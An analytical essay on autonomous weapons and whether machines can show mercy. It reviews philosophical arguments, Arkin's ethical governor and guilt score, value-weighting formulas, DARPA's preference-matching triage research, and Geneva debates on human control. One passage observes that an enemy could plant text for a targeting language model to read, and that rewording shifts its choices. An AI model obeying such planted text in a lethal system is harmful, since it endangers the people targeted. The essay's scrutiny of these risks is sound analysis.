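Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a harder case in *Army of None* (2018). His small team was watching an Afghan village when a girl of about six walked past, acting as a lookout for the Taliban. As Zając retells it, the team could either kill her or fail in its mission and risk an attack by a much larger force. The men never seriously considered killing her, though the law may have permitted it, since keeping lookout can count as taking a direct part in hostilities.

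Zając accepts that such cases call for compassion and common sense. He replies that a program could recognise most child soldiers by their height, and that an army could order its machines to capture them or leave them alone, especially since no soldier's life would depend on the machine. This would probably have saved the girl, but only because people had thought about children before sending the machine. No one is likely to have written a rule about a man holding up his trousers.

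### What does mercy cost?

The sergeant at Anzio thought his men should have killed the German, because the German's friends would now find out where the British trenches were. Heller agrees that mercy can also harm people. The German might later have executed prisoners, and an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose, which would be bad if it was defending its country. Alex Leveringhaus, a philosopher who wants soldiers to keep the freedom not to pull the trigger, accepts that mercy can be wrong, for example towards a militia about to commit a massacre.

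Zając describes how General Ulysses Grant spared Confederate troops during the American Civil War. As they fled Richmond across a bridge, Grant did not bring up artillery to fire on them. He said that he "had not the heart" to do it, and that he expected to capture them soon. For the next week the men he had spared fought his soldiers desperately, and he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas.

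Grant could at least estimate the risk and had the authority to impose it on his troops, but Zając argues that a private usually has neither the knowledge nor the authority. A private who spares an enemy exposes comrades to danger without asking them. Zając expects such mercy to do more harm than good on average if the private's side is fighting a just war, and if the war is unjust, the private should not be fighting in it. Zając makes exceptions for children and people forced to fight, and for wars like the First World War, in which sparing enemies could lead to an unspoken local truce.

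He gives no figures for the average, and a simple count of lives suggests the opposite. Suppose two armies of 100,000 fight a war in which each kills 10,000 of the other's soldiers. Each soldier then kills an average of 0.1 enemies in the whole war, so sparing a randomly chosen enemy saves one life and leads, on average, to at most about 0.1 deaths on one's own side. Sparing him would do more harm than good only if a life on one's own side counted for more than ten times as much, he was unusually dangerous, or his survival helped the wrong side win. The German at Anzio may well have been unusually dangerous if he had seen the trenches.

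Even if mercy usually saves lives, this does not show that anyone has a right to it. The bather whom Graves's sergeant shot was unlucky, but the sergeant broke no promise or rule. Zając's title claim, that there is no right to mercy, is therefore more convincing than his claim that mercy tends to be harmful.

### How often do soldiers hold their fire?

S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical battle. He said he learned this by interviewing units after combat. Many later writers took it as evidence that people have a deep resistance to killing.

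In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of statistics on how many soldiers fired. An officer who had usually attended the interviews did not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Marshall may have been guessing from general impressions. Soldiers also have reasons other than compassion not to fire, such as having no visible target, taking cover or saving ammunition.

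Heller uses a much higher figure, writing that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when the law permits it. But his footnote says that 90 per cent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy, and someone who shoots may miss, sometimes on purpose. Neither his figure nor Marshall's measures mercy. To measure it, researchers would have to count the occasions on which a soldier had a clear shot at a lawful target and was in no immediate danger, and find out how often he held his fire and why. Memoirs show that soldiers sometimes hold their fire in such cases, but not how often, because soldiers tend to write about unusual days.

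Mercy may save fewer people than we would expect from the number of merciful soldiers, because another soldier can shoot the man one soldier spares, as Graves's sergeant did. If each soldier has a 10 per cent chance of holding fire, an enemy whom one soldier sees survives one time in ten. If three soldiers see him and decide independently, all three must hold fire for him to survive, which happens one time in 1,000. The soldiers at Anzio talked before deciding, so their decisions were not independent, and the reluctant ones had a chance to persuade the others.

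Heller also argues that mercy belongs to an older kind of war. A bombardier at 25,000 feet or a soldier firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away cannot see anyone to pity, and a drone pilot may see people as little more than smudges on a screen. This is mostly right, but mercy depends on how well the attacker can see the target. Graves was hundreds of yards from the bather but was looking through a telescopic sight. Grant spared people from artillery because he could see them himself, but a gun crew that knew only the bridge's coordinates would have had no reason to hesitate.

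Replacing a rocket launcher with an autonomous weapon therefore removes very little mercy, but replacing a sniper may remove more. A drone pilot with a good camera is somewhere in between. Heller cites several studies in which drone operators had less post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat, but in another study he cites, pilots of crewed aircraft had even fewer psychiatric symptoms than drone operators. These studies measured distress after killing, which is a poor guide to how often someone decides not to kill.

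### Does everyone have a right to a human decision?

There are three arguments against letting machines choose whom to kill even if they make fewer mistakes than people. Peter Asaro's, in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), is based on the law. He argues that killing must not be arbitrary, and that the rules for deciding who may be killed need interpretation. Under the ICRC's guidance, for instance, a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities if his act is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Someone has to judge how these tests apply to an actual person, consider other interpretations and answer for the result. A commander can delegate this duty only to another responsible human being, not to a machine. Asaro concludes that every use of lethal force requires an informed and considered human decision, however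 accurate the machine, though he would let soldiers use a more accurate machine as an adviser.

Zając replies that a process that reliably follows the law cannot be arbitrary, so the objection is about whether the machine is reliable. Asaro's comparison of killing in war with a trial offers an answer. A court that convicted people by an accurate but unexplained test would still deny them the chance to challenge the evidence. But human enemies don't give soldiers this chance either. The man in the river can't question the sniper's evidence or appeal his decision. The comparison works better for the police, who can often arrest someone and let a court decide.

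Asaro's principle would also rule out some older practices. Heller notes that the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, attacks any submarine it finds within range, and that infantry sometimes fire into an area without knowing exactly where the enemy is. If a considered decision about the area is enough in these cases, it might also be enough for an autonomous weapon confined to a small area. Otherwise, armies would have to give up much more than autonomous weapons. The principle would also rule out many strikes that people approve. Asaro says that someone who must press a button without enough time or information may be no better than an automaton, and this would apply to an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is a man.

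Christof Heyns, formerly the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that letting machines decide whether to kill violates human dignity. In the passages that Heller quotes, Heyns says that killing is so grave that a human being should decide "afresh" each time whether to do it. He argues that a machine can't do justice to the decision because it has no morality and cannot die. In his view, letting it decide treats the person as an object to process and takes away any hope of mercy. Heyns thought this would be wrong even if the machine were more accurate.

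Heller objects that a bomb from a B-52 treats its victims no more personally than an autonomous weapon does. Human pilots flew the drones that people in Yemen feared more than soldiers, so their fear, which some critics of autonomous weapons cite, was not of machines that choose their own targets. Heller also quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that being killed by a person might be worse than being killed by a machine, because the victim knows that his killer could take pity on him and will not.

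Zając denies that a lawful attack treats anyone as an object. Soldiers shoot at an enemy because he is a threat, and must stop as soon as he surrenders. Zając suspects that Heyns really wants attackers to show mercy at least occasionally. If so, a right to a human decision is worth about as much as the chance that the human will decide not to shoot, and that chance is tiny for someone below a B-52 bomber.

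Sparrow's argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that we must treat even our enemies as persons. On this view, whatever a soldier does to an enemy should be a response to that person that the enemy could recognise as directed at him. The principle of distinction fits this idea, because a soldier who obeys it attacks someone for being a combatant and spares someone else for being a civilian. If a machine selects the target, nobody has responded to the particular person it kills, and Sparrow thinks this fails to respect that person's humanity.

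Sparrow then raises a serious objection to his own argument. The machine may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launches it is the one who kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is there either, and few people think that this alone makes firing it wrong. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt, and societies partly decide what counts as mutilation. Opinion surveys show strong hostility to robots that kill people. Sparrow takes this to mean that most people see such killing as treating a human being like vermin.

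He admits that this makes the case weaker than many critics of autonomous weapons would like. People who tell pollsters they dislike killer robots may do so because they expect the robots to make mistakes, and they might change their minds if the robots proved accurate. Zając adds that nobody offers vermin the chance to surrender. Still, a convention can be a good reason for a law. If most people, including soldiers, regard a way of dying as degrading, governments can take that into account without proving that it would be degrading in every possible society.

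Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow do not say how many lives it would be worth losing to preserve a human decision. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, three philosophers who share some of their concerns, accept that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might justify using autonomous weapons. Their view of a cut from 10,000 to 9,500 is less clear. Some people at risk might accept even a small reduction. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. He rightly objects that nobody consents freely when both options are attacks, but the residents' preference is still a reason to choose the option that kills fewer of them.

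### Real soldiers and future machines

Heller thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he intends. Real soldiers get tired and frightened, and they tend to see what they expect to see, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter. Heller concludes that machines will eventually obey the law better than people do.

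Heller has plenty of evidence that people perform badly, which makes it easier for a machine to do better, but his claim that machines would do better is a prediction. He rightly objects when critics compare real machines with ideal soldiers, but his own comparison has a similar flaw because it relies on machines that don't exist yet. A fair test would give the same scenes to trained soldiers and an actual system, and count both the civilians each attacked and the enemies each missed.

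*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos 2026), published by West Point's Modern War Institute, describes the sort of mistake Heller has in mind. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and coming closer, snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

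Compassion could not have prevented this, because Ramos believed he was protecting his men from an attack. His evidence may also have been weaker than it seemed. The intercepts suggested enemies were somewhere nearby, which gave everyone a reason to interpret movement as hostile. The snipers and machine-gunners may also have been watching the same movement.

Ramos remembers a panicked radio call, after which he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it. His honesty must have made it easier to find out what had gone wrong, but it came after the shooting. Rangers can also radio soldiers to stop shooting, while a family that soldiers mistake for fighters cannot. Not every soldier is as open as Ramos, and in the 2006 survey fewer than half were willing to report a member of their own unit for unethical behaviour.

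Ramos draws a different conclusion from Heller. He thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that a person should still decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude, but not in close combat on the ground, where a crouching child might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. His story is good evidence for giving soldiers a tool that checks their beliefs, but weak evidence for keeping the final decision human, since a human made the mistake and we don't know what a machine would have done with the same reports. A machine might have had every Ranger's position, or it might have relied on the same intercepts and fired sooner.

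### Who can refuse an order?

A soldier can also refuse an order to shoot. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine without moral judgement cannot resist an immoral order. Heller replies that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, whatever its commander said. He adds that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, given how many civilians they deliberately kill.

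The number of civilians killed is a poor measure of whether compassion restrains killing. Soldiers who obey an order to commit a massacre leave bodies and often witnesses, but there may be nothing to count if they refuse, or if an officer never gives the order because he expects them to refuse. We therefore know much more about soldiers obeying such orders than about soldiers refusing them.

Heller's solution also depends on who controls the program. An army that wants to obey the law might install such a block and make it difficult to remove, but a government that plans to shoot protesters would buy a weapon without one or have its engineers remove the block. The problem is most serious in policing and crowd control, which Asaro's proposed principle covers as well as war.

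Soldiers' refusals have sometimes mattered a great deal. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which a large crowd was defending, and the coup soon collapsed. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square, but the army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

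Governments can get around a refusal by finding someone more obedient, but this is harder if they need many people. Suppose an order must pass through ten officers in turn, any of whom can stop it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The order gets through about 35 per cent of the time. If machines replace all but two of the officers, it gets through 81 per cent of the time. The government could also find two loyal officers more easily than ten.

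Decision-support systems raise a milder version of this problem. A person still has to approve each strike and can refuse, but fewer people take part. If 20 soldiers using Maven really can do the work of 2,000, 1,980 people who might have objected are no longer involved.

Zając accepts that total obedience is a valid concern, since it could help authoritarian governments and make unjust wars easier to fight. He points out that this argument is about consequences and doesn't depend on whether a machine violates the dignity of the person it kills. It also applies to some weapons much more than to others. A government could turn armed street-patrol robots on its own citizens, but it could hardly do the same with an automatic naval gun that shoots down missiles.

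## How could human judgement be built into a weapon?

An armed force that wants a machine to do more than obey could try to build some of a good officer's judgement into it beforehand. Engineers have worked on four ways to do this: writing rules, weighting competing values, copying the choices of particular people, and using a language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can reason about a situation in words.

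| Design | Whose judgement enters | When | What happens in a case no one foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Lawyers and engineers who write the rules, and the commander who sets up the mission | Before the mission | The weapon applies whichever rules happen to fit |
| Weighted values | Whoever chooses what to score, on what scale, and how to set the weights | Before the scoring starts | The weapon still gets a score, which may leave out what matters most |
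| Copied choices | The people whose choices the engineers record | When those people answer test cases | The weapon treats the case like the nearest recorded ones |
| Language model | The writers of its training text, the company that trained it, and whoever writes its instructions | During training, and when someone writes the instructions | The model can reason about the new facts, but its answer is hard to predict |

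### Fixed rules: the ethical governor

The best-known set of rules comes from Ronald Arkin, who expects machines to behave better than soldiers. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works in five steps.

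1. It turns data from sensors and mission files into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks that the identification is certain enough. If not, the robot may look for a better view.
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when to fire). A single match blocks the attack.
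4. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule of engagement that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one, the robot does not fire.
5. It searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm. If even the best option does too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot holds its fire.

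Whenever the governor blocks an attack, it tells the operator which rule was responsible.

Arkin and his colleagues tested this in a computer simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. The control software proposes an attack, as it does for every identified enemy, but the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejects the release positions that would damage either building and finds one that spares both, though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

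The simulation set limits on collateral damage using a table with five levels of military importance. The governor allowed no collateral damage for a target at the lowest level, and even "high" damage for one at the highest. These values were invented for the demonstration. Whoever set them for a real system would be deciding how much civilian harm a military advantage can justify, a question on which experts disagree widely.

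The simulations showed that the program could apply its rules, but not that a drone could recognise a funeral, because Arkin and colleagues assume accurate identification as an input. They concede that in most situations such identification was beyond the technology of the time.

American forces attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. Dakota Digital Review's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* claims that a drone with such a governor would not have fired on it, because the governor's rules would have included the coordinates of hospitals. This is plausible if the hospital's coordinates are on the list. But the database entry for the school in Minab described a naval facility, so a governor that relied on it would have had no basis for blocking an attack.

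The same article accepts the objection that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. The governor blocks an attack when a check fails, but an unforeseen case may pass every check. For instance, if the rules of engagement had required attacks on enemy soldiers, the governor would have let a robot shoot the man Orwell spared.

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense meant to use his design. He said researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

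### A score for guilt

Arkin and his colleagues also designed a component that restricts the robot's weapons after an attack goes wrong. It keeps a running score called guilt, and each attack can only add to it. In their example, the addition is

guilt = *a* × (∞ × friendly casualties + 1 × civilian casualties + 50 × excess civilian casualties + 25 × excess damage to buildings)

"Excess" means beyond what the target's importance allowed. The factor *a* is 1 for low-importance missions, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same deaths add less guilt on a more important mission. The full model also has a threshold for each robot and a term for criticism from its operators.

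In the simulation, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance predicts no civilian harm and bombs an enemy unit. Troops on the ground then report two dead civilians, and a nearby building is badly damaged. The software counts one level of excess for each kind of harm, so the score rises by 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75. This is above the limit for the most destructive weapons, so the helicopter can no longer use its guided bombs. It attacks a second target with missiles and again kills civilians unexpectedly. The score reaches the maximum of 100, and all the helicopter's weapons lock until an operator overrides the lock or people review the mission, though it can still carry out reconnaissance.

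The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from harm beyond the permitted level. If the software had predicted both deaths and the governor had accepted them, the robot would have gained 1.5 points and kept its bombs. At that rate it could kill 133 civilians without reaching 100 points. Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose the weights arbitrarily. Different weights would give a different result, but someone would still have to choose them.

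The component works like a fuse, disarming the robot after its estimate of casualties proves badly wrong. This is useful because the robot may be wrong again for the same reason. But the component acts only after people have died, and only if someone counts them. In the simulation, it took two attacks to disarm the robot. Arkin and his colleagues say that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" is the name of a variable.

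### Can the data supply the weights?

The governor's rules mostly permit or forbid, whereas a commander often has to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose a way to set the weights for such trade-offs automatically. The method is meant for a commander who uses a computer to explore far more scenarios than any person could judge one by one. People would design the ethical measures beforehand, a formula would set the weights, and people would then choose among a few options at the end. They add that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire.

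In their example, they scored an imaginary weapon on two measures in two kinds of scenario. "Force protection" stands for the military advantage of attacking, and "proportionality" for how ethically acceptable the attack would be. In the first kind of scenario, force protection averaged 15 with a variance (a measure of spread) of 7, and proportionality averaged 4 with a variance of 1. In the second, force protection averaged 8 with a variance of 2.5, and proportionality averaged 10 with a variance of 4. The figures come from 1,200 random numbers that stood in for a simulation, not from decisions made by commanders.

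The first formula uses the split of each measure's variance between the scenarios, which is 74 to 26 per cent for force protection and 20 to 80 for proportionality. It calculates the entropy of each split, which is highest when the shares are equal, and gives more weight to the measure with the higher entropy. The second formula gives a measure more weight the further its split lies from the one a human expert predicted. The third compares the entropies of the two measures.

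| Formula | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Score of scenario 1 | Score of scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from the expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison of entropies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

A higher score means the weapon is better suited to that scenario. The first scenario scores highest whenever force protection has more than about 46 per cent of the weight, so the ranking depends on the choice of formula.

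Akay and colleagues weight measures by their spread because, they argue, a measure that hardly varies cannot help anyone choose. For example, they conclude that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense if the commander must pick one of the options. If each would kill about 100 civilians, the death toll doesn't help to choose between them. But it may be an excellent reason to reject them all, and a formula that gives it less weight would hide that reason.

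The formulas also have odd consequences. Akay and colleagues say that a measure with a similar variance everywhere should get less weight. The first formula does the opposite, because it weights measures by their entropy, which is highest when the variances are equal. Weighting by one minus the entropy (measured in bits) would fit their aim better. It would give force protection a weight of 38 per cent and rank the second scenario first. Under the second formula, proportionality would get zero weight if an expert predicted its split perfectly. When there are only two measures, the third formula gives them equal weights whatever the data.

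Akay and colleagues accept that weights like these measure how informative a number is, which is different from how much it matters morally. They assume that the decision-maker has already built moral importance into the scale of each measure, and that someone has solved the problem of measuring ethics. The choice of scale can change the ranking, since doubling every proportionality score would put the second scenario first under every formula while leaving all the weights unchanged. Whoever sets the scale therefore makes the moral judgement, possibly months before the weapon is used.

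### Copying the choices of particular people

Engineers can watch what experts choose instead of asking them for numbers. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does this in a programme called In the Moment. Its manager, Matt Turek, said in an announcement (DARPA, 2022) that ordinary tests of AI need people to agree on the right answer, but that people disagree about some difficult decisions. The programme therefore tests whether an algorithm decides as a trusted person would.

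Its first subject was medical triage, the decision about whom to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides triage scenarios in which each choice has a label, such as high or low on risk aversion. Other labels cover fairness and "moral desert", or how much a patient deserves help. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case with two patients, in which a thief has the worse wounds. A language model without special instructions treats the thief first because of his injuries, but a medic who cares a lot about moral desert might treat the other patient first.

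Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how one company's algorithm imitates such a medic. The language model only rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the medic's profile. Suppose the medic scores 0.8 for desert, and the model rates "treat the victim first" at 0.9 and "treat the thief first" at 0.2. The algorithm picks "treat the victim first" because it is only 0.1 away from the medic's score. For a medic who scored 0.3, the algorithm would pick "treat the thief first". Kitware (2025) reported that this kind of matching improved its alignment score, which measures closeness to the target profile, by 31 per cent on average.

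The fullest results come from the programme's evaluation team. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant made a series of triage decisions, then saw the decisions of several AI systems. When participants had to choose between a system matched to them and an unmatched one, they handed the task to the matched one 85 per cent of the time. They also trusted a system more if it made decisions similar to theirs, as *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports. But the link was weak, with a correlation of about 0.22, so similarity explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

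British researchers have since run a similar trial. In October 2025, medics at two bases judged the decisions of a lead medic without knowing that it was an AI. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, described the trial in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026 but gave no results.

These experiments measure whether people like a system that resembles them, not whether it decides well. One attribute tested is "affiliation focus", the tendency to treat members of one's own unit first. A medic with this preference may happily delegate to a machine that shares it. But Article 10 of Additional Protocol I forbids distinguishing among the wounded on any but medical grounds, so the machine would be copying the medic's fault.

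Nobody in these trials decided whether to attack anyone, and the programme's second phase has moved to cybersecurity. Engineers who wanted to copy officers' decisions about strikes would again have to choose which officers to learn from. They would also have trouble with unforeseen cases, because a profile contains only the attributes that someone thought to measure. For example, they could not tell from a medic's views on thieves whether he would shoot a six-year-old lookout.

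A more ambitious version would train a machine on many examples until it acquired something like moral habits, much as children do. Dakota Digital Review favours this approach but reports Arkin's objection that nobody could reliably predict what such a machine would do, and that it could not give the real reasons for its choices. The article replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they often make up their justifications afterwards. The reply is fair about reasons but less reassuring about prediction, because every drone running the same program could behave in the same unexpected way.

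### Measuring how hard a decision is

DARPA has a second programme, ASIMOV, for testing autonomous systems. DARPA's *ASIMOV* says the programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* confirms that the programme does not develop autonomous systems of its own. A useful scale would rate an attack on a tank in an empty desert as easy and a search for fighters among wounded men as hard, and a system might be ready for the first but not the second.

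DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. One went jointly to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). Akay and colleagues work at the University of New South Wales, though they name only the Department of Defense as a funder. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from ASIMOV yet. When it does, the scale itself will need checking. For instance, if experts rate a case as easy but disagree about what to do, the scale leaves something out.

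### Reasoning in words

Language models handle situations that nobody described in advance better than the other designs do. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, gives the example of a commander who says during an operation that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks. Older software could search only for things it was programmed to find. A language model connected to the sensors could work out what to look for, find a patch of blue like the hostage's clothing in footage from three cameras, and explain why it flagged a particular truck.

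Davidovic thinks this flexibility is also the danger. If drone footage, a patrol's report and an intercepted message disagree about the size of a convoy, the model interprets the disagreement and the officer sees the result. The officer still approves the strike, so the system counts as decision support, but much of the judgement has already happened. She argues that this makes human control ineffective in those parts of the process. It is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such systems, although the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for them in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

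*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 commercial language models on military legal and ethical rules and found significant deficiencies. A model that gets the rules wrong can hardly apply them to a new case. But even a model that can reproduce the law of surrender perfectly might fail to apply it to a man who raises only one hand.

It also matters whether the model gives the same answer when the same case is described in different words. The triage research offers some evidence on this, although it was designed to test something else. Kitware's system and *ALIGN* steer language models largely through written instructions and examples. McVay and colleagues report that matched systems came significantly closer to a person's profile than unmatched ones on all four attributes they tested, and that this held across different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. So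 changing the text that a model receives can reliably change its moral choices. Designers can use this to steer the model, but it is a problem if a tired clerk writes "hostile" where another would have written "unidentified", or if an enemy plants a message for the model to read.

The test suggested earlier for proportionality could also vary the wording of a case. The testers could call a man "the target" or "the individual", and ask either whether firing is permissible or whether holding fire is required. They would put each version to the model many times, then change a fact that matters, such as whether the man has dropped his rifle, and see whether the answer changes. A model that always refused to fire would pass the first part, because its answer wouldn't depend on the wording, but it would fail the second.

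### Would any of this be compassion?

A compassionate soldier usually recognises that someone is suffering, feels something about it, and is inclined to spare or help that person. These responses do not always occur together. A torturer recognises suffering very well, and a soldier who follows an order to spare children may feel nothing at all.

The governor only applies a rule, and Arkin and colleagues admit that they left out the emotion of compassion because there were too few scientific models of it to copy. But they argue that a robot which strictly obeys the law still shows compassion towards civilians and the wounded, because the law already contains a good deal of it. This is reasonable where the law requires compassion, but it leaves out mercy towards people whom soldiers may lawfully kill, like the German at Anzio.

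Programmers could add rules that are more merciful than the law requires, such as "do not attack a person who is alone and unarmed unless a commander confirms it". Armed forces can already make their rules of engagement stricter than the law. Such a rule would also avoid Zając's objection that a private lacks the authority to put comrades at risk, because a commander would approve the rule and could estimate the risk beforehand. However, enemies who learned of the rule would leave their rifles behind whenever they moved between positions.

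The other designs can also produce merciful behaviour. Engineers can set the weights to favour restraint, or build a system that copies an officer who often holds fire. A language model might describe a man's pain and recommend sparing him, but this is poor evidence that it feels anything, because it learned those words from people who did. None of the researchers behind these designs claims to have built a machine that feels.

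A man who is about to be shot benefits as much from a rule that saves his life as from a feeling that does. The difference mattered to Heyns, who thought the decision to kill belongs to a being that can understand what death is. Feeling may also have a practical advantage over rules, because it can lead someone to make an exception that nobody planned, as Orwell did. A language model might make a similar exception, but it might equally shoot someone the rules would have spared.

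### The man crawling towards a rifle

Suppose an armed drone is watching a fighter with a badly wounded leg. He lies in the open, with no civilians nearby, and starts crawling towards a rifle five metres away. He may want the rifle, or cover in the ditch just beyond it. Article 41 protects him only while he is out of the fight, so his intention matters, but the drone can't observe it. At ten centimetres a second, he will take 50 seconds to reach the rifle. The nearest friendly soldiers are out of his sight, so waiting to see whether he picks it up adds little risk.

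With the *ethical governor*, the outcome depends on how the recognition software labels the man. If it labels him as wounded and out of the fight, the governor blocks the attack and sends friendly troops a request to take him prisoner. If it labels him as an enemy soldier in the permitted zone, and the rules require attacks on enemy soldiers, the drone fires. A programmer who had thought of this case could have added an instruction to wait until the man grasps the rifle. On a mission of medium importance, his unexpected death would add 0.75 × (1 + 50) = 38.25 points of guilt, but only if a later review found that he was out of the fight.

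*Weighted values* might do worse. No civilians are present, so firing and waiting both score 10 out of 10 for proportionality, which concerns harm to civilians. If firing scores 9 for force protection and waiting scores 5, firing wins whenever force protection has any weight. The engineers would have to add a third measure, restraint towards the wounded, on which firing might score 1 and waiting 9. Waiting would then win unless force protection had more than twice the weight of restraint. But the engineers would add that measure only if they had thought of wounded fighters, and its weight might depend on how much the scores happened to vary in a simulation.

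A drone that *copies an officer* would take the action closest to that officer's profile. Suppose that firing rates 0.2 for restraint and waiting rates 0.9. The drone would wait if the officer scored 0.8 for restraint and shoot if the officer scored 0.3. Both officers may be experienced and respected, but whether the drone shoots the man depends on which of them filled in the questionnaire.

A *language model* is the most likely of the four to take the ditch into account. It could also generate options that nobody had listed, such as a warning through a loudspeaker or a shot at the rifle. However, its output depends on the description it receives. "A wounded man is crawling towards a ditch, and a rifle lies in his path" may produce a different answer from "an enemy combatant is moving to recover his weapon", even though both descriptions are accurate.

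Engineers could combine the designs so that any of them could stop an attack but none could order one. But the designs would probably all rely on the same camera and recognition software, just as the five reviewers all read the same file. If the software didn't detect the man's wound, the rules, the weights and the officer's profile would all treat him as a healthy soldier going to fetch his rifle.

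## When must a human judge, and what do governments require?

Engineers can write a weapon's rules months before it flies, a commander can set its limits an hour before, and an operator with a working radio link can look at the target a second before it fires. Most governments accept that people have to exercise judgement at some point, but they disagree about when, and about whether a treaty should settle the question.

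Suppose a commander sends an armed drone on a two-hour mission to attack radar vehicles near a village. The drone carries four missiles and picks its own targets among vehicles of that type. Before launch, the commander checks that the enemy's radar vehicles are in fields two kilometres from the nearest house. Eighty minutes later, one of them drives into the village and parks beside the market.

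### Before the launch or before each strike?

Asaro defends the strictest view, that a person must consider each use of lethal force. Under this view, the drone would have to send a picture of the radar and wait for an answer. The reviewer would probably notice the market and refuse, although reviewers who lack time or evidence sometimes approve bad targets. But the drone would then be a decision-support system, and it could not attack while jamming cut its link.

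The ICRC argues that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Its delegate took this position at the last session of a group of government experts in Geneva, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. People must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects. A commander can do much of this before launch by restricting the types of target, the area and the duration.

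The length of a flight matters because the commander's judgement goes out of date. If there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that a radar will move in among civilians in a village, the chance that it has done so is 19 per cent after a two-hour flight, but about 3 per cent after 20 minutes. A commander could send the drone on six 20-minute flights and check the village before each one.

The ICRC also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radar vehicles. A truck that is a lawful target only while it carries rockets may have been unloaded before the drone arrives.

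Norway's delegate argued that a judgement before launch is not always enough, because Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians and therefore requires a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on that assessment. It also wanted a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make before someone must authorise more. With such a limit, a commander could let a drone carrying four missiles fire one, then decide about the other three.

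Singapore objected to similar wording from Ireland, arguing that in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law requires one. Singapore's objection is strong for a gun that shoots down missiles, but weak for a drone that flies for two hours. The commander could at least program the drone to return if it loses its link.

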